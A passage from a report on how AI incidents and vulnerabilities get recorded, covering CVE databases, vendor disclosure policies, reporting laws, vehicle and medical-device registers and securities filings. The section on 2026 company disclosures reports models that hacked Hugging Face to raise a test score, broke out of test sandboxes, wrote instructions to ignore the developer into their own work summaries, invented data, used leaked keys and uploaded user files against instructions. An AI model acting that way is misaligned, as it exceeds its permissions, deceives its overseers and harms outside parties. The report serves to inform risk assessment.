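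Advisories have no field showing whether a language model is involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to check every package by hand. CVE records have a similar problem. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. An assessor checking one product can avoid the problem by searching for the names of the product's packages, as in the worked assessment later in this report.

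### How often the model plays a part

A flaw in an AI package may have nothing to do with AI. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model is involved in such flaws. They took 230 open-source components from Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and gathered 2,888 unique records about them from NVD, GitHub and the Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database. Five security researchers then reviewed the records.

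Ma and colleagues judged only 116 flaws to be related to language models. In 41 of these, or 1.4% of all the flaws they reviewed, an attacker needed the model to do something, such as write a database query or choose a tool. They also cite an earlier dataset in which the model was a necessary step in 11 of 1,229 flaws (0.9%).

These figures differ from those of Shifat and colleagues, who linked most of their advisories to language models, mainly because the two studies used different definitions. Shifat and colleagues classified packages by their purpose, while Ma and colleagues asked what an attacker would need. A login error in a chatbot tool would therefore count as linked to language models under the first definition, but would not be among Ma and colleagues' 41.

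The rare flaws that involve the model may be unusually serious. Twenty-one of the 41 were rated critical, a larger share than among the other flaws. The paper's abstract and results section give different figures, so it's unclear how much larger. Ma and colleagues left out cases with insufficient evidence, so 41 may be an undercount.

### Which flaws companies want to hear about

A flaw is more likely to reach a database if somebody can report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from the product lists of the research firm Gartner. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the vendors. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without payment, and the rest offered little more than a contact address.

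Only 8% of companies that provide models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. A lack of records about a data science platform is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many of those policies accepted or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
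|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a proprietary model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

Although the numbers are small, the pattern is clear: companies want to hear about flaws that expose data or their own intellectual property, and mostly don't want reports that a model said something false or offensive. Eight vendors excluded reports without a demonstrable impact, seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model, and five excluded failures that a researcher couldn't reproduce consistently. Google argues in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That makes sense from a security team's point of view, but a jailbreak can still harm that user, for example a teenager asking about self-harm.

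Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 AIID incidents linked to 47 of the vendors. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, which many policies exclude. Vulnerability databases are therefore likely to cover least the failures that appear most often in incident databases. Someone assessing a companion chatbot, for example, can't treat a short list of CVEs as evidence that its conversations are safe.

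Companies are changing their policies quickly. At least 20 revised their treatment of AI flaws in 2024, and more than 15 did so in 2025 by August. Researchers can still publish a finding when a company has no reporting channel, but they lose one of the easier routes.

### The tilt towards open-source software

Both studies of published flaws cover open-source software, and so do most of AVID's entries. Anyone can download the six models that AVID's maintainers tested with garak. Outsiders can inspect open code and run open models as often as they like. Users of open-source software also need a public notice of a flaw, because they have to install the fix themselves.

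A company that runs a closed service can often fix a flaw without its customers doing anything, and may see little reason to publish it. Some of these flaws do get CVE numbers, such as one in Microsoft's Azure AI Face Service that AVID lists. But a popular open-source tool will generally have a longer record than a closed competitor even if the two are equally secure, so a buyer who simply picked the product with fewer CVEs would favor companies that disclose less.

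### NVD's cutback in April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to add details to every CVE record in the NVD. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in early 2026 they were nearly a third higher than the year before. NIST processed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up. The Record's *NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions surge* (2026) traces the backlog to 2024, when the database had 21 staff and budget and staff cuts left 90% of submissions without added details.

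NIST now prioritizes three groups of flaws: those listed in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, those in products that the federal government uses, and those in software it considers critical. Other flaws still appear in NVD, but are labelled "lowest priority". NIST also moved all backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. Users can request details for a particular record by email.

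A small AI package is unlikely to qualify unless someone has already attacked it, so a missing severity score does not mean that a flaw is minor. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has supplied one. The submitter is often the vendor, which has an interest in a low score.

A search by product may miss records that have no product list. Ma and colleagues searched by product or package for their 230 components and found 550 records in NVD, 1,489 in GitHub's database and 1,751 in OSV. The gap has other causes too, including advisories that have no CVE number. Even so, GitHub or OSV is a better place to start when checking open-source AI packages.

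### Flaws found by AI

AI systems have also become good at finding flaws in ordinary software, and this is changing what the totals mean. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer then at Cisco, had forecast 70,135 for the whole of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). His forecast was far above an earlier industry forecast of 50,000, but the ten-month count already exceeded it.

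The number of records listing an AI system as the finder of the flaw rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in January to October 2026. The 2026 count is less than 3% of that year's total, but the true share is higher because most records don't name any tool. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the timing fits the arrival of capable AI systems, but that the share due to AI is still unknown.

Many of the newly recorded flaws are old, so the increase is not evidence that software became twice as dangerous in a year. Among flaws of known age, people reported severe ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. These flaws existed all along, but the chance that somebody would find and record them rose. That chance is similar to the inclusion probability of an incident. Speakers at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July made a similar point, and Gamblin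 reminded participants that CVE is a naming system whose growth doesn't measure risk.

Six organisations, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, also account for two thirds of the growth. Lbath and colleagues found that vendors' records of flaws in their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties rose 1.6-fold. A company that scans its own code thoroughly will therefore look worse in the database than one that doesn't.

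Many of the flaws that AI has found may not be in any database yet. A finding needs human review before it becomes a CVE record, and participants in the forum complained of duplicates, false positives and invented details. Repairs are slow too. By November 2026, developers had fixed only 165 of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported directly to the maintainers of third-party software.

Assessors therefore can't compare CVE counts from before and after 2026. A later section covers how to forecast which of the new flaws attackers will use.

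### Why some AI flaws have no complete fix

The studies of published records suggest that AI software mostly has the same flaws as traditional software. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, comes close to the opposite conclusion. It examines the parts of a generative AI system, from the training data through the layers of the model to the user interface, and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability, most of which differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws.

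Both findings can be true, because Shifat and colleagues examined what people had published in a system designed for code, while Alhajjar and colleagues examined where weaknesses could arise, whether or not anyone had published an example. If a weakness has no obvious fix and no vendor accepts reports of it, GitHub's advisories won't contain it, however common it is. But a list of possible weaknesses doesn't show how often attackers use them, and conventional coding errors may in fact cause most of the damage.

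For an assessment, the most important point in the RAND study is that many model weaknesses cannot be repaired like conventional flaws, which an engineer can fix by rewriting particular lines of code. These weaknesses come from the model's training data, architecture and training objective, so there is no faulty line to correct. Developers can retrain the model or add filters, which may make a failure rarer without eliminating it. The same weakness can also persist in the next version of the model and in every product built on it.

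Alhajjar and colleagues consider weaknesses in training data the greatest overall risk. They also consider the interfaces that accept users' text and retrieved documents a major point of exposure. They recommend checking where data came from, limiting what the system can do, and monitoring it in use.

An assessor should record coding errors and prompt injection differently in a risk register. The entry for a coding error in a package can name the version that fixes it, and the owner can close the entry after the update. An entry for prompt injection should stay open and list the controls that limit the damage, with a date for retesting them.

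### Should model behaviour get CVE numbers?

Piao and colleagues describe the case for using CVE. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model, and it should be recorded the same way because the victim's loss is the same. CVE already covers some vulnerabilities involving language models. AVID lists a 2024 CVE for a prompt injection that let an outsider run code through GPT Academic, a tool for researchers, and a 2025 CVE for the coding assistant Cursor.

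There is also a practical argument for recording AI vulnerabilities in CVE, since companies already have staff and software that act on CVE numbers, and a separate system for AI would have to build all of that from nothing. Cisco favours using established frameworks for AI security, and notes that a CWE working group now reviews proposed AI weaknesses. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes existing efforts to categorise AI weaknesses, including AVID and ATLAS, as incomplete or inconsistent.

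The main objection to giving jailbreaks CVE numbers is that a CVE record describes a flaw in particular versions of a particular product, while a jailbreak often affects more than one product. Of the 66 jailbreak entries in AVID, 52 concern more than one model. *FLARE-AI* describes such shared flaws as particularly difficult to handle because several companies have to coordinate their response. It's also unclear what would count as a separate flaw. People can reword a successful jailbreak indefinitely, and giving each wording its own number would fill the list with entries that help no one.

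CVSS scores fit even less well. In version 3.1 of the system, the impact part of the score starts from

1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A),

where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. If all three are 0, the severity score is 0 regardless of anything else. Consider a hiring model that unfairly rejects older applicants. It leaks nothing, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs without interruption, so it scores 0 out of 10.

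Stretching "integrity" to include wrong output would make nearly every mistake a model makes a security flaw. The score also doesn't account for how often a failure occurs, apart from a rough rating of how difficult the attack is. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in ten conversations could get the same score as one that does so once in ten million.

Dividing the cases by their effect is probably the most workable answer. If a model's output lets somebody read data or run commands without permission, the flaw belongs in CVE, usually under the name of the application that treated the output as safe. The CVE programme seems to be moving this way. CVE Board minutes describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get numbers, and emphasise that most of the issues arise in applications rather than in models.

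Bias, false answers and harmful advice need a different kind of record, one that gives the exact model version, the test used and the failure rate. AVID's measurements are the closest public records of this kind, but they cover few models. For most products, the assessor will have to run the tests.

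## What regulators and AI companies report

Besides running tests, an assessor can try to find out what a product's developer already knows. Companies see failures that journalists never hear about, and several laws now require them to report the most serious ones. Most of these reports go to authorities that don't publish them. The main public sources are two US registers, one for vehicle crashes and one for medical devices, and the cases that AI companies began to disclose voluntarily in 2026.

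### Legal duties in the EU and the US

| Law | Who reports what | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities | In practice, probably December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk": serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | August 2025 |
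| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products: exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | National cybersecurity teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
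| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models: safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

None of these laws creates a public register of individual reports. California comes closest, as its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from January 2027, but the reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. An assessor buying a product can still ask the vendor whether it has filed any reports, and can make future notifications a condition of the contract.

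The thresholds are also high. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), which quotes the definition, points out that a telephone network whose AI gradually degrades the service would not meet the infrastructure threshold. The definition also excludes near misses.

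Providers probably do not have to file any Article 73 reports before December 2027. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, as Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so on paper it still applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections.

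Under the Omnibus, the AI Office also becomes the only supervisor, and will receive serious incident reports, when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This rule would cover a chatbot from a company that trains its own models, but generally not a bank's chatbot that runs on another company's model.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies, but only to providers of the most capable models, those classed as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An EU code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach,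 ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Some events don't fit these categories. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that this was not clearly either a security breach or serious harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report a more serious case, in which its models hacked the company Hugging Face, but that it may not require reports of similar incidents in future.

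California's definition is narrower still. A "critical safety incident" means any of the following: theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law reserves "catastrophic" for dangers such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single event. These reports would therefore probably be of little use to someone assessing an ordinary business application, even if California published them in full.

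The US has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. H.R. 9333, the bill that would define incident terms, is also meant to create a path to federal reporting. McGregor describes its starting points as voluntary and expects a difficult political argument over terms and thresholds. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the main addition since May 2026. Its reporting duty began on 11 September, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, and applies to products with digital elements whether or not they use AI. It could cover an attack on an AI agent's software, but not a biased decision by that agent. India has a similar gap. In 2025, Agarwal and Nene reviewed its telecommunications, cybersecurity and data protection rules and found duties to report cyberattacks and data breaches,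 but none specific to AI failures.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, which drive without human supervision, and driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it still counts if a driver-assistance system hands back control just before the collision. NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets that anyone can download.

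The first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Nobody was hurt in 108 of them. Few newspapers would have covered most of those, so a database built from news reports would have missed them. The main benefit of mandatory reporting is that it records minor events as well as dramatic ones, so an assessor can see what usually goes wrong.

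The same release listed 392 crashes with driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. Tesla had a great many cars with the system on the road, and they send crash data to the company automatically. Other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. The order required companies to report the crashes they knew about, so a Tesla crash was more likely to be listed. The counts therefore don't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous.

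The register has other limits:

- It contains no mileage, so it can't give a crash rate without exposure data from elsewhere.
- A manufacturer and an operator may each report the same crash, and companies also file updates, so the number of reports exceeds the number of crashes.
- Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative as confidential business information, which may leave a record with a date and a place but no account of what happened.
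- A revision in June 2025 extended the deadline for serious crashes to five days and dropped crashes of automated vehicles that caused only minor property damage. Totals from before and after that date are not comparable.

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee an honest report. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, so anyone relying on them would have misunderstood both the severity of the accident and its cause. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

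### Adverse-event reports for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a much larger register. A manufacturer must report within 30 days if its medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause such harm. The deadline is five working days if the company has to act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year and publishes them in a searchable database, long known as MAUDE.

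The malfunction rule is the most useful part for an assessor because it captures failures before they hurt anyone. For example, a report may describe software that attached a scan to the wrong patient's file and a technician who noticed in time.

But the records have no field that identifies AI. An assessor has to look up relevant products in the FDA's separate list of AI-enabled devices, search for each by name, and then read the reports to see whether the AI was involved in the problem, since a report about an AI-equipped scanner may only describe a broken cable. The FDA also warns that a report doesn't establish that the device caused the harm, and that rates of harm can't be calculated from the reports alone. Some manufacturers may combine similar malfunctions in quarterly summaries, so one record can cover many events.

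The most serious gap in mandatory reporting is errors that look like normal operation, because someone has to recognise a failure before it can be reported. AI errors of judgement are often hard to recognise from a single case. A nurse notices when a pump stops, but if an image-reading program misses a small tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and nobody may think of the software when the cancer appears a year later.

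### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

No comparable register exists for general-purpose AI, so most of what the public knows about developers' own incidents comes from the developers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes hundreds of agents that coordinated on a message board and hacked Hugging Face to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

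On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for reporting misalignment, its term for AI systems that fail to follow human values and safety goals. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case, which safety and alignment teams then place on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, usually those involving third parties, take longer. Security or legal obligations can delay any disclosure. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if their superiors overrule a disclosure.

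OpenAI released six cases at the same time:

- An unreleased model wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries it kept of its own work, including directions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model searched public code for leaked access keys and used one while answering questions about company earnings. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up.
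- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites, without asking the user, to obtain citations or search results.
- Models in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through an internal file store.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

*Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six cases involved unreleased models or training runs. Most would be hazards under the OECD's definitions, because nobody outside the company is known to have suffered harm. Like vulnerability records, they are still useful. For example, a business that gives an agent customer files and internet access could test whether the agent uploads those files to a public site, and block such sites whatever the test shows.

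The disclosures can arrive late. The oldest case dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, so the company may have noticed some of them long after they happened. OpenAI also decides which cases qualify, so the number of published reports is a poor measure of how often its models misbehave.

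Ten days later Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. The figure, which comes from unnamed sources, covers episodes in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing safeguards, hijacking websites or trying to avoid monitors. It includes failed attempts. Some incidents happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

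The total is therefore not comparable with AIID's. It also depends heavily on how much testing the companies do. Anthropic reports that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs, in an experiment where it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. According to Mills's sources, AI companies do hundreds of thousands of runs or more. The 1.5% is more informative to an assessor than the total because it comes with a denominator and a description of the test.

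Some of the episodes did affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached the Australian government website mentioned earlier. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Security experts quoted by Fried and Sabin thought that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents, and OpenAI partly agreed. If they are right, the incidents reflect how the companies ran their tests as much as how the models behave, and a well-isolated product might not have the same problem.

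The European Commission may establish more of the facts. In October it asked both companies for details of the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Supporters of an investigation could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

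### Incidents and securities filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. These filings are public, and a company can be held liable for misleading statements in them, so they might seem a good place to learn what can go wrong with a vendor's AI.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Risks Count?*, using 9,001 incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (a kappa of 0.92).

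For 1,901 incidents there were filings from both before and after the event. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next filing or reported the incident directly:

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
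| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The average conceals large differences between kinds of harm. The next table gives the share of incidents in the "neither" group.

| Kind of harm | All years | Earlier incidents | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% | 61% (2016–19) | 19% |
| Discrimination and toxic content that affect groups or society | 60% | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
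| Harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 98% | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

Companies had disclosed only 1% of the harms to society in advance. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, the figure rose to 29%, so chance doesn't explain the pattern. Their explanation is that companies include a risk in their filings when it could cost them money. A person who suffers discrimination can sue, but disinformation harms the public at large and rarely gives anyone a legal claim.

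The improvement since 2024 may be smaller than it looks. A match requires only that the filing mention the right type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI. After the US regulator issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to mention cybersecurity risk whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the disclosures became less useful for anticipating breaches. Much of the recent rise in AI disclosure could likewise be standard wording.

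The filings are an even weaker source of incidents. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. After an incident, Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging it. So a warning that something "may" happen isn't evidence that it hasn't already happened.

An assessor should also consider the company's role and size. Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 58% of incidents in which they provided the system, but for only 24% of those in which they deployed someone else's. Amazon had done so for 8 of 150 incidents, perhaps because even a serious AI failure is small compared with the company's revenue. Tesla, whose business depends much more on its driver-assistance features, had done so for 93%.

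The study's three databases cover large, English-speaking companies best. Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe what an incident cost, so they can't tell whether a company left out a risk because the risk was financially trivial or because the company preferred not to mention it. They also had to exclude private companies. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the regulator, and OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company that files, except Alphabet.

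## Which incidents are missing and why

When Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with securities filings, they found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Most of the public record therefore exists because an outsider noticed a harm and reported it. Many harms go unreported, and the reported ones aren't typical of the rest.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

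Mengesha and colleagues identify six filters a harm must pass before it becomes a database record. Nobody can give an example of a harm that went completely unrecorded, so several of the cases below surfaced late or by an unusual route.

- **Detection:** someone has to notice the harm. Speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Users see only their own bad transcripts, so it took researchers with matched recordings to find the gap.
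- **Attribution:** someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. In 2022 a navigation system allegedly gave a surgeon faulty guidance during a sinus operation, and the patient had a stroke. AIID added the case only in 2026. A stroke after an operation looks like a surgical complication unless somebody has a reason to examine the software.
- **Recording:** someone has to make a record, and the record has to survive. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has described the pattern.
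- **Disclosure:** the record has to reach someone who will report it. Governments may keep a terrorism-related incident secret for reasons of national security, however good their own files are.
- **Capture:** the database has to pick up the report. A scam video that purportedly used AI to imitate the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić dates from 2023. AIID gained it in 2026, after Atherton searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites for cases the database had missed.
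- **Scope:** the report has to fit the database's definition. When Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM's entries, they dropped spyware attacks unless the summary mentioned AI as part of how the spyware worked. A summary that left out this detail would have cost them the case.

A harm's inclusion probability is the product of its chances of passing each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones. If a harm has a 90% chance at each of the six filters, its inclusion probability is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If it has a 50% chance at each, the probability is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Two equally common types of harm with these chances would appear in the database in a ratio of about 34 to 1.

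The percentages are illustrative, but they show how moderate differences at each stage can compound into a large difference in the record. They also show why it is hard to fix the problem at a single stage. If editors found more reports and raised the chance of capture from 50% to 90%, the second harm's chance of inclusion would rise only from 1.6% to 2.8%.

Mengesha and colleagues place a fatal crash of a driverless car near the top of the range, because a regulator investigates it and nobody doubts that the car was driving itself. They place a credit-scoring model near the bottom, and lawsuits over biased algorithms in between, because the harm has been recorded but someone still has to show that the algorithm caused it.

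### Slow harms and the rise in fraud

The clearest sign that AIID is missing slow harms is how few socioeconomic and environmental incidents it contains. The AI Incident Tracker classifies AIID's incidents using the MIT AI Risk Repository's risk categories, which include a domain for socioeconomic and environmental harms such as job losses, worse working conditions and energy use. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Timeline* shows no more than three AIID incidents in this domain for any year, which can't realistically reflect how often AI affects people's jobs or the environment. A gradual loss of work has no obvious date and often no identifiable victim, so it rarely produces the specific event that AIID's editors require.

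Fraud, by contrast, has a victim, involves a sum of money and often features a famous person. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview* attributes 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those reported in 2025, to malicious actors. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 329 of the 426 incidents in the malicious actors domain. System safety, failures and limitations come next, with 22% of all incidents. According to the repository, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

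The share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. A surge in fraud reports would lower this share even if systems failed just as often as before, so the decline doesn't show that AI systems became more reliable.

Editors' choices about where to look also affect the share of incidents that involve fraud. AIID gained 109 incidents between February and April 2026. Atherton classed 22 of them as synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud, the largest category. At least nine of the 22 came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, where Atherton was looking for missed cases to correct a bias towards English. Without those nine, the category's share of the new incidents falls from 20% to 13%.

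Errors in the labels add some uncertainty. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test in which two experts independently classified 10 incidents and eight language models classified the same ones. The experts agreed only weakly with each other on the severity of harm (a kappa of 0.31). Several models matched or beat that figure when compared with the experts' final consensus, but it is a low standard. For risk domains, most models did about as well as the experts, though with 10 incidents a single changed label moves the result by ten percentage points. The domain figures are good enough to show that AIID contains many fraud incidents, but the severity ratings need checking against the reports before anyone relies on them.

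### What the study of children's incidents missed

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,331 incidents in which a child was harmed or plausibly at risk. Of these, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. Two researchers coded each incident for harm to the individual child, harm to society and the failure most directly involved.

Sexualisation was the most common individual harm, with 316 incidents, four times the 79 for addiction and compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation is the bigger problem. A fake nude picture circulating in a school is a discrete event that parents and police can act on, whereas dependence on a chatbot builds up in private over months and may never make the news.

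The study has several other limits that apply to most research of this kind:

- The sources were mostly in English and did not include children's own accounts.
- The databases sometimes listed related events separately, so one episode could count more than once.
- For 112 incidents, the reports had too little detail to show what harm the child had suffered.
- On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

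An assessor of a children's product could still use the study to learn what kinds of harm have occurred, but its ranking of those harms is a poor guide to which dangers are greatest. This is especially true for a companion app, whose most likely harms are among those the press covers least.

### Language, fame and internal systems

Atherton argues that many incidents stay in local records if editors follow only the most visible stories in English. For example, scammers can use the same template in any country, but each version impersonates someone people there trust, such as an Albanian emergency doctor or a Kosovan cardiologist. An English-language search for celebrity deepfakes is unlikely to find either. AIID now invites reports from non-English sources, but it depends on volunteers who happen to read those sources, so an empty result for a country may mean that nobody has looked for incidents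 there.

Famous companies dominate the records too. Five of them (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings, though the study covered only companies that file with the US regulator. Part of this concentration must be real, because these companies have enormous numbers of users and so more opportunities to cause harm. But journalists also have more reason to write about a mistake by Google than about the same mistake by a small supplier, and the counts don't show how much each effect contributes.

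Searching by company also misses many incidents of malicious use. Malicious actors account for 43% of the 9,001 incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' full collection but only 8% of those they could match to a filing. The main reason is that in 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious cases, nobody had identified the company whose system the criminals used. A buyer who looks up a voice-cloning company by name may therefore find few reports of fraud, even if fraudsters often use its product.

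Failures of internal systems are even harder to find. In one case that became public, Kiro, an AI coding tool that Amazon used internally, was reportedly involved in a 13-hour outage of a cloud service that outside customers used in mainland China. If the tool had damaged only Amazon's own files, only employees would have known, and they would probably have had to keep quiet. No study has measured how many such cases are missing, but a company that plans to use AI for internal work will probably find few close precedents in the databases.

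### Does liability keep companies quiet?

Companies have the best information about their own failures, but McGregor argues that the law discourages them from writing it down. To sue for damages, a person has to show a harm. An incident record describes a harm, often with its cause, and a court may order the company to give the record to the other side.

McGregor thinks this pressure is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Courts increasingly treat software as a product that can be defective. Many companies do collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as a harm.

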